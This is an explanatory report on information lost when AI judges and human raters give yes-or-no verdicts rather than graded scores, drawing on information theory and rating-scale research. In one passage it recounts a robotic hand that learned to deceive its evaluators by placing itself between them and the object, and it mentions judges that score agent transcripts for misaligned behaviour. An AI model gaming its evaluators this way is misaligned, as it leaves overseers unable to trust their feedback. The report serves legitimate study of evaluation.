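# How Much Information Is Lost When AI Evaluators Give Only Yes-or-No Verdicts

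## AI evaluators, their response formats and what losing information means

An AI evaluator is a language model that judges an AI system's output, such as an answer to a question, a piece of code or the record of an agent's actions. This is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and the evaluating model is called the judge. People also do this work, and much of the theory about it comes from work on human raters, so this report uses "evaluator" for both.

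Cost led people to use AI evaluators. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and widely cited account, explains that human ratings are expensive and laborious to collect, and that it is very hard to write a rule-based program to replace them for open-ended questions. Older automatic measures compare an answer with a reference answer, which is little help when many different answers would be good.

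An operator writes a prompt containing the task, the output, the criterion for judging it and an instruction on how to reply. The evaluator, or judge, replies, and a program extracts the result. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) writes this as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes one or more candidate outputs C and returns a result R. The instruction on how to reply sets the response format, which is the set of answers the judge may give. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Format is the Filter* that people who use judges to build training data usually choose the format once, for convenience. Often the only allowed answers are accept and reject. A judge that would have rated one output slightly below acceptable and another far below it then returns "reject" for both. The question is how much information is lost this way, and for which purposes the loss matters.

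### Four uses of a report

A judge's report can work as a gate that either lets an output through or stops it. A judge might check an agent's action before the agent carries it out, or a code change before it reaches the main program. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists filtering data, checking reasoning and checking whether agents comply with desired behaviour among the jobs of judges.

Judges' reports also determine which outputs people review and which they keep. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, one model probes another through simulated conversations, and judges then score every transcript on several dimensions so that human reviewers see the most concerning ones. Someone building a training set has a judge score every candidate and keeps the top fraction. Similarly, a system can generate several answers to one question and return the one the judge rates highest.

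People also use AI evaluators to measure a system's overall behaviour, such as how often it deceives or gives wrong advice, so no single output matters much. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a judge model scoring the transcripts for misaligned behaviour.

Finally, developers train models on evaluators' reports. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which each question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the judge returns true or false on each criterion. The answer's reward is the total weight of the criteria it met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward answers more likely.

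### One answer in six formats

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The answer works for lists of odd length, but for lists of even length it returns the upper of the two middle values instead of their average. The table shows an invented judge report on this answer in each format. The instructions in the first four rows follow the prompts of Gondara and colleagues.

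| Format | Instruction to the evaluator | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Binary verdict | Is the response of acceptable quality? One word. | REJECT |
| Graded rating | 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), with 3 as acceptable | 2 |
| 0 to 100 score | 0 is unusable, 100 is flawless | 45 |
| Comparison | Which of two responses is better, and is it slightly or much better? | The other one, slightly |
| Probability | How likely is it that the response is acceptable? | 0.3 |
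| Written critique | Describe what is right and wrong with the response | Correct for odd-length lists. For even-length lists it returns the upper middle value, not the average. |

The result of a comparison depends on the alternative, so the same function would win against a program that crashes. The operator can get a probability from the judge by asking for a number or by reading the verdict probability, which is the probability the model assigns to "yes" against "no" when it writes its verdict. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) mentions earlier uses of the probability of "yes" to measure how correct an answer is in mathematics, coding and image generation. A critique can stand alone, or come before or after a verdict.

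*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between how much a type of feedback conveys and how efficient it is to use. Numerical scores are more expressive than comparisons, but they take more mental effort from human evaluators and vary more from one person to the next. Picking a label takes little effort. Free text conveys a great deal per judgment but is hard to turn into a training signal. Part of the case for binary verdicts is that they are quick to give and any program can act on them.

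A rating can also be converted into a yes-or-no verdict, but not the reverse. Under the rule "3 or more passes", the rating of 2 becomes REJECT, but someone who sees only REJECT can't tell whether the rating would have been 1 or 2. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this by asking every judge for a graded verdict and applying the cutoff themselves.

### Quality, evidence and report

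All these reports come at the end of the same short chain. The output has a quality *q* on the criterion that the operator has set. The evaluator reads the output and forms evidence *x*, a graded internal impression, which is the quality plus some error:

*x* = *q* + error

The format then turns *x* into a report. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to judges' ratings. The model comes from the statistics of educational testing, where *q* is a student's ability. A rating scale uses cut points to divide the line on which *x* lies into bands, and the rating is the band that contains *x*.

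On a line where 0 is a middling output, the cut points might be at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If the median function has a quality of −0.6 and the judge's error on this occasion is −0.2, then *x* = −0.8, which is in the second band, so the rating is 2. A binary format keeps only one cut point, the cut-off. If the cut-off is −0.5, evidence of −0.8 and evidence of −2.4 both become REJECT, although the latter might come from a program that does not run at all.

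The same description applies to other formats with small changes. A comparison depends on the difference between the evidence for two outputs. The probability that an output is acceptable rises steadily with *x*, so stating it precisely preserves nearly all the information in *x*. The critique fits worst because it includes the detail about even-length lists, which a position on a line can't represent. A calculation about *q* alone will therefore undervalue critiques for anyone who wants to repair the output.

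The model simplifies in other ways too. Quality often has several dimensions, and a language model may not store it as a single number. The response format can also affect the evidence itself. A judge that writes a critique before its verdict can use that text to reach the verdict, and may have found a fault it would otherwise have missed. In the model's terms, the critique changes *x* rather than improving the report of the same *x*.

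### Measuring information in bits

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set out the measure that people still use. One bit is what a device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome before anyone sees it. For outcomes with probabilities *p* it is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to predict, and a two-headed coin has none.

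A binary verdict can therefore carry at most one bit, and it carries that much only when the evaluator accepts half of what it judges. The maximum is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, for a 1 to 5 rating and about 6.7 bits for a whole-number score from 0 to 100. An evaluator can reach the maximum without giving any information about the outputs. For example, one that accepted or rejected outputs by tossing a coin would produce a full bit of entropy with every verdict.

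Mutual information deals with this. It is the uncertainty about the quality before the report, minus the average uncertainty that remains after it:

I(*q*; report) = H(*q*) − H(*q* | report)

Someone flips a fair coin and calls out the result over a bad telephone line, and the listener mishears one call in 100. Before the call, the listener's uncertainty is 1 bit. After the listener hears "heads", the odds are 99 to 1 that the coin landed heads, which leaves 0.08 bit of uncertainty, so the call has carried 0.92 bit. Shannon works through the same error rate for a stream of symbols and explains that subtracting the errors, which would give 0.99, is wrong because the listener does not know which calls were misheard. If half the calls come through wrong, the line carries no information, since the listener could do as well by flipping a coin at home, but subtracting the errors would still give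 half a bit.

The same reasoning applies to an evaluator as to a telephone line. If half of all outputs are faulty, and the evaluator wrongly passes one faulty output in ten and wrongly rejects one sound output in ten, each verdict carries 0.53 bits of information about whether the output is faulty. Although the evaluator is right 90 per cent of the time, its verdict removes only a little more than half of the uncertainty.

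No report computed from *x* can carry more information about *q* than *x* does. If Anna has the evidence *x* and Ben has only the report, Anna can produce Ben's report by applying the format to *x*, using dice to imitate any chance involved. She can therefore work out anything about the quality that Ben can, but Ben can seldom recover *x* from the report.

Shannon separates noise, which is random, from distortion, which always turns the same signal into the same result. The receiver can reverse distortion as long as no two signals produce the same result. For example, ratings of 1 to 5 can be recovered after being rewritten as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, but scores of −0.8 and −2.4 can't be recovered once a cut-off has turned both into the same verdict. The argument about Anna and Ben doesn't show how much information about quality is lost this way, which has to be calculated.

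### What the evaluator never saw and what the format removed

Information about quality can be lost at two points. The first is in the evidence, when the evaluator does not see the relevant facts, runs out of time or lacks the skill. Casper and colleagues cite a robotic hand trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The evaluators saw only flat images of a three-dimensional scene and could not tell whether the hand was holding the object or just in front of it, so the hand learned to place itself between them and the object. Scoring the hand from 0 to 100 would not have helped them, and neither would giving a probability, at least until they suspected that the grasp was not real.

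The rest of the loss happens between the evidence and the report. In symbols, the uncertainty about *q* that a report leaves behind splits exactly into two parts:

H(*q*) − I(*q*; report) = [H(*q*) − I(*q*; *x*)] + [I(*q*; *x*) − I(*q*; report)]

The first bracket is what the evaluator never saw, and the second is what the format removed. Comparisons between binary verdicts and their alternatives concern only the second, because a better format cannot recover evidence that the evaluator never had. People often confuse the two, blaming the yes-or-no format for a wrong verdict when the evaluator missed the bug and would have rated the program 5 out of 5.

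### Why the loss depends on the use

Bits measure how much information is lost, but not how much the loss matters to anyone using the verdict. In the gate example, the operator will either merge the code change or send it back. If the evaluator's cut-off is exactly where the operator would set it, every value of *x* on the same side of it leads to the same action. The verdict still carries less information about *q* than the evidence did, but seeing the exact value of *x* would not change the operator's decision.

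If a yes-or-no judge rejects sixty changes in a day and a reviewer has time for only five, the verdicts don't show which five are the worst or which are closest to passing. They also can't identify the best of eight answers if the judge accepts more than one. In training, when several answers to one question all get the same verdict, the learning algorithm has no signal for favoring one over another. However, a large number of yes-or-no verdicts may work well for estimating a failure rate if the analyst knows how often they are wrong.

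The purpose of an evaluation can also change after it has been run. An operator who later decides to be stricter can apply a new cut-off to stored scores, but has to run the judge again if only the ACCEPT and REJECT verdicts were kept.

The information lost also depends on the criterion. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives a typical yes-or-no prompt, which asks whether an article supports a given sentence. When the true answer is nearly always a clear yes or a clear no, and the judge can tell which, a binary format loses little because the evidence falls far from the cut-off. It can lose more on a question like "Is this response of acceptable quality?", because quality comes in degrees and many outputs will fall near the cut-off.

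### Reliability, validity, calibration and kappa

Reliability is the share of the variation in reports that reflects real differences between outputs rather than error. Choi and colleagues interpret a reliability of 0.7 to mean that 70 per cent of the variation is real and 30 per cent is measurement error. Test–retest reliability is a simpler, related measure of how closely an evaluator agrees with itself when it judges the same outputs again.

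Validity is whether the evaluator measures the quality it is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues set two conditions for it. The verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect that quality, and it should change when an edit does. A thermometer welded to a fixed reading, their example, meets only the first condition. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, make a similar point about comparisons. A judge that always prefers the first answer in the prompt would get a perfect test–retest score but have the worst possible position bias.

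An evaluator that gives probabilities is well calibrated if they match the observed frequencies. For example, about 30 per cent of the outputs to which it gives a 0.3 chance of being acceptable should turn out to be acceptable. Poor calibration need not mean lost information. If an evaluator gives 0.9 whenever the true frequency is 0.7, and gives a different number for every other frequency, anyone with enough checked cases can correct its numbers by replacing 0.9 with 0.7.

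Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two evaluators, often a judge and a human, after allowing for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a human and a judge each accept 90 outputs out of 100 and give the same verdict on 86. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. A judge that accepted all 100 without reading them would agree with the human more often, on 90 outputs, but its kappa would be zero.

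## How much a single cut-off discards

If the evaluator's evidence follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), an exact formula gives how much information a single cut-off discards. Let *x* be the evidence, measured in standard deviations from its average. The evaluator accepts an output if *x* is above a cut-off *t*. Let *V* be 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and let *p* be the share of outputs accepted.

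The correlation between *V* and *x* measures how closely the verdict follows the evidence. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Because *x* averages zero, its covariance with *V* is the average of *x* times *V*, and only the accepted outputs contribute to that:

∫ₜ^∞ *x* φ(*x*) d*x* = φ(*t*)

Here φ(*t*) = e^(−*t*²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. The standard deviation of *V* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and that of *x* is 1, so

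correlation of *V* with *x* = φ(*t*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

The same factor applies to any quantity that rises in a straight line with the evidence, such as the quality *q* or a human expert's score. If the quantity's correlation with the evidence is *r*, its correlation with the verdict is *r* times the factor. A squared correlation is the share of variance that one quantity accounts for in another, so squaring the factor gives the verdict's efficiency, the share of the evidence's statistical information that the verdict retains.

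For a cut-off at the median, φ(0) = 0.399 and √(*p*(1 − *p*)) = 0.5. The factor is 0.798, and its square is 2/π, or 0.637. The efficiency falls as the cut-off moves away from the middle:

| Cut-off | Outputs rejected | Factor | Efficiency | Verdicts worth 100 graded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the median | 50% | 0.798 | 64% | 157 |
| 0.5 SD below | 31% | 0.762 | 58% | 172 |
| 1 SD below | 16% | 0.662 | 44% | 228 |
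| 1.5 SD below | 6.7% | 0.519 | 27% | 372 |
| 2 SD below | 2.3% | 0.362 | 13% | 763 |

The last column applies to estimating a small change in average quality. A cut-off above the median has the same efficiency as one the same distance below it.

*Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that a yes-or-no answer about a normally distributed observation keeps at most 2/π (about 64%) of the information about the average, whatever the question, even if each question is chosen using the earlier answers.

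### Why rare-fault detectors lose most

With a cut-off two standard deviations below the average, the evaluator rejects about one output in 44. A rejection is very informative, because the evidence for rejected outputs averages −2.37. The other 43 get ACCEPT, and their evidence averages 0.06, almost the same as the average for all outputs. An ACCEPT therefore hardly changes what the reader should believe.

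The efficiency formula combines the two to give the share of the variance in the evidence that lies between the accepted and rejected groups rather than within them. With a median split, the group averages are −0.80 and 0.80, and the difference between them accounts for 64 per cent of the variance. With a cut-off two standard deviations from the mean, nearly all the variance is among the accepted outputs, which all receive the same verdict. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) reports the same pattern in estimates of disease prevalence, with the largest losses when prevalence is close to 0 or 100 per cent.

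Suppose a developer is testing whether a new version of a model is better than the old one, and the true improvement is a tenth of a standard deviation. With graded reports, the developer needs about 1,570 outputs from each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That number rises to about 2,470 with verdicts cut at the median, and to about 12,000 with verdicts that reject only the worst 2.3 per cent.

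A strict gate only needs its cut-off in the right place, so the lost information becomes a problem when someone reuses the gate's verdicts to compare models. For that comparison, a question that half the outputs fail provides almost five times as much information per output as one that nearly all of them pass.

### Lost correlations and lost power

Much of the work on this loss comes from psychology, where researchers often split people into high and low groups by their questionnaire scores. Cohen (1983) derived the formula above in *The Cost of Dichotomization*. The paper's text gives the share of variance that survives a split at the mean as .637, which matches 2/π. The abstract gives .647, which seems to be a misprint. Cohen calculated that a cut 0.81 standard deviations from the mean loses half the variance, even though 21 per cent of cases still fall in the smaller group.

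Cohen also expressed the loss as statistical power, the probability that a study will detect a relationship that really exists. With a true correlation of 0.30 and a sample of 80 cases, such as 80 outputs scored by both a judge and a human, graded scores give a power of .78. Splitting one of the variables at the mean reduces the power to .57, the same as discarding 30 of the cases and keeping graded scores for the other 50. A cut at one standard deviation from the mean reduces it to .43, equivalent to keeping only 35 cases. A power of .80 requires 84 cases with graded scores and 133 after a split at the mean.

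In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) drew 50 observations from a simulated population in which two variables had a correlation of .40. The correlation in the sample was .30, which was statistically significant (*p* = .03). Splitting one variable at its median reduced the correlation to .21, which was no longer significant (*p* = .15), and splitting both reduced it to .06 (*p* = .78). In the population, the first split would have reduced the correlation a little less sharply, from .40 to .32. Even so, that reduction would lower statistical power from .84 to .63, equivalent to collecting 32 observations instead of 50.

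A median split can also increase a correlation by chance. MacCallum and colleagues counted how often this happened in 10,000 samples for each of several combinations of sample size and true correlation. With a true correlation of .30, it happened in 2,430 samples when each had 50 observations, and in 434 when each had 300. So if an operator tries a binary and a graded prompt on 50 outputs, and the binary one agrees better with human scores, that is only weak evidence that the binary prompt is better.

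The case in which both variables are binary is common with AI evaluators, because people often check a judge's verdicts against a human's verdicts. Cohen assumed that the factor of .798 would simply apply twice, leaving .637*r*. MacCallum and colleagues point out that this is wrong, and that for two splits at the mean the correlation becomes

(2/π) arcsin(*r*)

The two formulas give nearly the same result when *r* is small, but not when the evaluators are good. If the graded impressions of a judge and a human have a correlation of 0.9, Cohen's method gives a correlation of 0.57 between their verdicts, and the correct formula gives 0.71. The judge and the human would agree on 86 per cent of outputs, and their kappa would also be 0.71. A reader who saw only that kappa might think the two evaluators judged quality quite differently, when much of their disagreement came from outputs near the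 cut-off.

Splitting noisy scores into two groups keeps their original measurement error and adds another error by treating everyone in a group as the same. For example, evidence with a reliability of 0.5 has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, but a median-split verdict based on that evidence has a correlation of 0.56. People sometimes defend a split by arguing that the original scores are too noisy for their finer differences to mean anything, which Cohen calls a misconception.

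Medical researchers seem to add patients to make up for the information lost with binary outcomes, but not enough of them. Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, summarizes a study with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomized trials, about two-thirds of which had a binary outcome. Those trials had larger samples on average than the ones with numerical outcomes, but their standard errors were also larger and fewer of their results were significant. The comparison is rough because some outcomes, such as death, are inherently binary, and trials that use them may differ in other ways.

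One reader of Erik's post had often heard doctors say that they need binary data because they have to make binary decisions. The reader countered that a track coach also has to make a binary decision, whether to pick a runner, but still uses a stopwatch that shows seconds instead of "fast" and "slow".

### What a few more levels recover

Most of the loss comes from having only one cut-off. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, studied how to turn a continuous electrical signal into a fixed number of levels. Max calculated where to put the cut points so that the squared error would be as small as possible. For a normal signal with a variance of 1, the smallest possible error is 0.363 with two levels and 0.190 with three. One minus the error is the share of the variance that survives:

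| Levels | Best cut points, in standard deviations | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 64% |
| 3 | ±0.61 | 81% |
| 4 | 0, ±0.98 | 88% |
| 5 | ±0.38, ±1.24 | 92% |
| 6 | 0, ±0.66, ±1.45 | 94% |
| 7 | ±0.28, ±0.87, ±1.61 | 96% |

Max's answer, worked out for transmitting signals, also applies to ratings. Eubank (1982) notes in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation* that in 1957 the statistician D. R. Cox posed the problem of grouping data with the least loss of information, and that this problem is equivalent to minimizing the variance within groups, which is Max's squared error.

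Adding a third level recovers almost half of the information that a yes-or-no verdict discards, and using five levels recovers more than three-quarters. The exact cut points matter fairly little. The 1 to 5 scale applied earlier to the median function, with cut points at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, keeps 91 per cent of the information. But the extra levels help only if the evaluator uses them. A judge that gives almost every output a 4 or a 5 is effectively applying a single cut-off, however many levels the prompt offers.

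More levels are worth having when the evidence is very precise. Iannario, Monti and Scalera (2021), in *The number of response categories in ordered response models*, calculated how accurately an analyst can estimate the effect of a factor on a rating. In one of their models, the factor accounts for about 69 per cent of the variance in the underlying response. The variance of the estimate is 5.07 with three equally spaced levels, 3.18 with five, 2.66 with seven and 2.20 with twenty. Five levels are thus about 69 per cent as efficient as twenty in this model, compared with the 92 per cent in Max's calculation. The efficiency is lower because each band is wide compared with the small amount of remaining noise. Across their models, increasing the number of levels up to seven usually brought considerable gains, but going beyond ten brought little.

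### Counting the loss in bits

Efficiency is most useful when samples are large and relationships are weak. To measure how much a single report conveys about a single output, one can count bits instead. The number of bits depends on how good the evaluator is.

Suppose that the quality and the evaluator's error are both normal and have the same variance, so that the reliability is 0.5. Let *S* be the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the quality divided by the variance of the error. Graded evidence then carries

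I(*q*; *x*) = ½ log₂(1 + *S*)

Here *S* = 1, which gives 0.50 bits. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2026) uses the same expression to set an upper limit for noisy measurements in general.

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so for the verdict it is easier to calculate it as the uncertainty about the verdict minus the uncertainty that would remain if the quality were known. With a median split, the verdict has an entropy of 1 bit. The evaluator accepts an output whose quality is *q* standard deviations above the average if *q* plus the error is above zero. The probability of this is Φ(*q*), the area under the bell curve to the left of *q*, which is 50 per cent for an average output and 84 per cent for one with *q* = 1.

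Φ(*q*) is also the output's percentile rank in quality, and percentile ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining uncertainty is therefore the average entropy of a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1:

∫₀¹ H(*u*) d*u* = 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72

The verdict carries 1 − 0.72, or 0.28 bits, which is 56 per cent of the 0.50 bits in the evidence.

The same calculation for other evaluators, again with a cut-off at the median, gives the following:

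| Reliability of the evidence | Bits in graded evidence | Bits in the verdict | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 0.54 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 1.66 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 3.32 | 0.90 | 27% |

For a very poor evaluator, the share approaches 2/π again. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* shows that when a signal is weak, its sign carries about 0.459 bits for each unit of *S*, while the full measurement carries at most 0.721 bits, a ratio of 2/π. The same factor applies to radio receivers that record only the sign of the incoming signal. *Low SNR Asymptotic Rates of Vector Channels with One-Bit Outputs* (2017) shows that it also holds for receivers with several antennas, provided the noise at each antenna is independent.

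A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, while the information in the evaluator's evidence grows without limit as the evaluator improves. For an already good evaluator, each fourfold reduction in error variance adds about one bit to the evidence. A yes-or-no format that discards little of the information from a crude evaluator can therefore discard most of the information from a much better one.

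### Where the assumptions matter

Cohen acknowledged that the bell curve is a simplifying assumption. He thought the factors might be 1 to 15 per cent higher for real data, and that only extreme departures from normality would change the conclusion. *The effect of dichotomization of skewed adjustment covariates* finds a similar loss for skewed variables, although the best place to cut depends on the skew.

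A median split discards the differences between outputs within each group, so the loss depends on how the evidence is distributed. The split keeps 64 per cent of the variance if the evidence follows a bell curve, and 75 per cent if it is spread evenly over a range. It keeps only 50 per cent for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. If the evidence takes just two values, the split keeps all of the variance.

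The calculations for comparing two systems also assume that the better system's whole bell curve is shifted by the same amount. In the comments on Erik's post, a reader, Mathias, considers two groups with the same average of 0 but standard deviations of 1 and 2. In the first group, 31 per cent fall below a cut-off of −0.5, compared with 40 per cent in the second. Average graded scores would show no difference between two AI systems like these, while yes-or-no verdicts would show that one fails more often. Erik replies that whether this is good or bad depends on the context. The difference in failure rates is the result that matters to someone concerned with failures, but an analyst who kept the graded scores could also find it by looking at their spread or applying the cut-off afterwards.

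A binary split can have more power than the full scale. *Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes* (2025) simulates clinical trials that rank patients' outcomes from worst to best. When the treatment improves the odds by the same factor at every level, every possible split has less power than the full ranking. In some scenarios, though, the treatment makes the worst outcome rarer and all the others slightly more common, and counting only the worst outcome then has the most power. Nobody can tell in advance which split will be best. An update that fixes crashes and changes nothing else might be a similar case, and a developer who knew that beforehand would do well to count crashes.

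A more serious objection is that the calculations let the evaluator report a grade as faithfully as a verdict. An evaluator may know perfectly well that an answer is acceptable and still choose between 62 and 67 more or less at random. Suppose that giving a grade adds random noise whose variance is *v* times the variance of the evidence. The squared correlation between the grade and the evidence is then 1/(1 + *v*), and it falls to the level of a median-split verdict when

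1/(1 + *v*) = 2/π, so *v* = π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.57

The verdict is the better report if the variance of the noise is more than 57 per cent of the variance of the evidence, which is a lot of noise. On a 0 to 100 scale where the evidence alone would give scores a standard deviation of 20 points, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 15. The break-even point falls to about 45 per cent for a well-placed five-level rating, because the rating starts from 92 per cent efficiency. It is also lower for a precise evaluator if the comparison is in bits, at about 48 per cent when the reliability is 0.9. For a verdict that rejects only the worst 2.3 per cent of outputs to be better, the variance of the noise would have to be more than 6.6 times that of the evidence.

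These figures also overstate how much information a yes-or-no verdict keeps, because they assume that the evaluator applies exactly the same cut-off every time. If the cut-off varies, the verdict loses more information, and grading on a finer scale has to add even more noise before it becomes the worse choice. Experiments on human and AI raters can test whether finer scales add that much noise.

Some qualities really do have only two values. A program either passes its test suite or fails it, and nobody is interested in how close a failing program came to passing. MacCallum and colleagues mention this as one of two arguments that could justify a split, the other being some benefit that makes up for the lost information. The evidence about such a quality forms two overlapping humps, one for faulty outputs and one for sound ones. Even perfect evidence can carry no more than one bit about which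 hump an output belongs to, so the gap closes as the evaluator improves and the humps move apart, instead of growing without limit.

With a weaker evaluator the humps overlap, and a verdict still discards how sure the evaluator was. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* gives a medical example in which even the best cut-off loses about a third of the information. Another reader of Erik's post gives the example of lipase, an enzyme that doctors measure in the blood to diagnose acute pancreatitis. Levels above a cut-off of 300 units are, taken together, about nine times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. But a patient with a level of 301 gets the same positive result as a patient with a level of 3,000, even though 301 is very weak evidence, being nearly as common in one group as in the other, and 3,000 is strong evidence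 of the disease.

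## How many levels human and AI raters actually use

Psychologists have argued since the 1920s about how many levels of a rating scale people can use, and researchers have recently begun to measure this in AI judges.

### People choosing among 2 to 101 options

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them students at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they had been to. Everyone first gave the place an overall score from 0 to 100. They then rated five aspects of its service, such as promptness, once on each of ten scales with 2 to 11 options and once by writing a number from 0 to 100. Each person got the scales in a different random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

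| Options | Test–retest reliability | Correlation of the five-answer total with the overall score | Correlation of one answer with that aspect's total over all scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .88 | .83 | .87 |
| 3 | .86 | .82 | .90 |
| 4 | .89 | .85 | .92 |
| 5 | .91 | .87 | .95 |
| 7 | .93 | .87 | .97 |
| 9 | .94 | .89 | .96 |
| 11 | .92 | .88 | .96 |
| 101 | .90 | .89 | .96 |

The scales with two, three and four options did worst on every measure in the table, and most of the improvement came by about seven options. The two-option scale had significantly lower test–retest reliability than the scales with six to ten options, and a significantly lower correlation in the last column than every other scale. The differences in the middle column could be due to chance.

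Preston and Colman also measured each scale's discriminating power, meaning how clearly it separated the third of people with the highest overall scores from the third with the lowest. The *t* statistic for the difference was 19.2 with two options, 16.8 with three and 23.7 with nine. Three options did no better than two on this measure or on test–retest reliability, although in theory a third level should recover almost half of the information that a yes-or-no verdict loses.

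The two-option scale lost less information than theory predicts for a single cut-off. Its correlation with the overall score was 93 per cent of the best scale's, while the theory predicts 80 per cent when normally distributed evidence is split at the median. This is partly because Preston and Colman added up five answers before calculating the correlation, and five yes-or-no answers can produce six different totals.

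The results also suggest roughly how much noise a very fine scale adds. Test–retest reliability fell from .94 with eight or nine options to .90 with 101, which corresponds to extra noise of about 4 per cent of the variance. If these reliabilities are also for totals of five answers, the extra noise in a single answer could be as high as about 20 per cent. A median-split verdict becomes the better report only when the noise reaches 57 per cent.

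The participants rated the two-option scale 87 out of 100 for speed, against 71 for the 101-point scale. But they gave it only 18 for how well it let them express their feelings, against 79 for the 101-point scale. They also didn't find it especially easy to use, and rated the five-option scale highest for ease.

### Earlier disputes, and a case where two options nearly sufficed

Preston and Colman's results fall between the positions in an older dispute, summarized in their paper, over how many options a rating scale needs. Garner suggested in 1960 that people convey the most information with more than 20 options. Green and Rao found in 1970 that six or seven were enough and that further options added little. In 1971, after comparing scales with 2 to 19 options, Matell and Jacoby concluded that reliability and validity don't depend on the number of options, so two may be adequate.

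In *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) simulated answers to 30 questions, using two to nine options and samples of 50 to 500 people. Reliability and validity both rose with the number of options, but they fell off below four and hardly improved above seven, so the best range was four to seven.

Merging answer options can lose less information in a real questionnaire. López Pina (2005), in *Ítems politómicos vs. dicotómicos*, reanalysed 294 Americans' answers to 20 questions about depression. Each question asked how often in the past week the person had felt a certain way, with four options from "rarely" to most days. López Pina then merged the options to test the effect of having fewer. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the questions rank people, was .893 with all four options. It fell to .870 when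 every answer above the lowest counted as a yes, and to .853 when only the top two did. The yes-or-no totals correlated with the original totals at .92 and .94.

It helped the yes-or-no version here that 20 yes-or-no answers add up to a total with 21 possible values, so the questionnaire as a whole still had plenty of levels. It also helped that most people in the sample had few symptoms. The average total was 8.9 out of 60, so at least 55 per cent of the answers were the lowest option and the upper options were little used. López Pina warns that the result may not hold for a less skewed sample.

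### Why reliability levels off, and when it peaks

*Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales* (Sun, Schmidt and Henry, 2025) uses simulations to investigate why some studies find a best number of options and others find only diminishing returns from adding more. The simulated raters work like the evaluator described earlier, with a true score in place of the output's quality. The cut points are evenly spaced between −2 and 2, and the true scores have a standard deviation of 1.

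Sun and colleagues first kept the size of the error the same for every scale. The correlation between ratings and true scores rose steeply up to about five options and levelled off somewhere between five and ten. Increasing the number of options to 100 neither raised nor lowered the correlation. Once the range of scores each option covers is smaller than the typical error, adding options mostly records the error in more detail.

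They then let the error grow with the number of options, because someone who can reliably tell a 1 from a 2 on a five-point scale may be unable to do so on a 100-point scale. In the mildest of three conditions, which covered 2 to 20 options, the standard deviation of the error was a fortieth of the number of options. It was a twentieth in the middle condition and a tenth in the steepest. This time there was a best number of options, which was seven in the mildest condition, five in the middle one and four in the steepest.

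The peak appears because a new cut point recovers a lot of information when there are only two or three levels and very little when there are ten, while the error keeps growing at the same rate. For a single question in the steepest condition, the correlation between the rating and the true score works out as follows:

| Options | Standard deviation of the error | Correlation with the true score |
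|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | .78 |
| 4 | 0.4 | .87 |
| 8 | 0.8 | .76 |
| 20 | 2.0 | .42 |

If raters behaved like this, a yes-or-no question would be better than any scale with eight or more options. But the result depends on how fast the error grows, which Sun and colleagues assumed rather than measured. If their steepest condition were extended to 101 options, the error would be about ten times as large as the differences between true scores, and the ratings would be nearly worthless. Yet the ratings from Preston and Colman's participants had a test–retest reliability of .90 with 101 options, slightly higher than with two.

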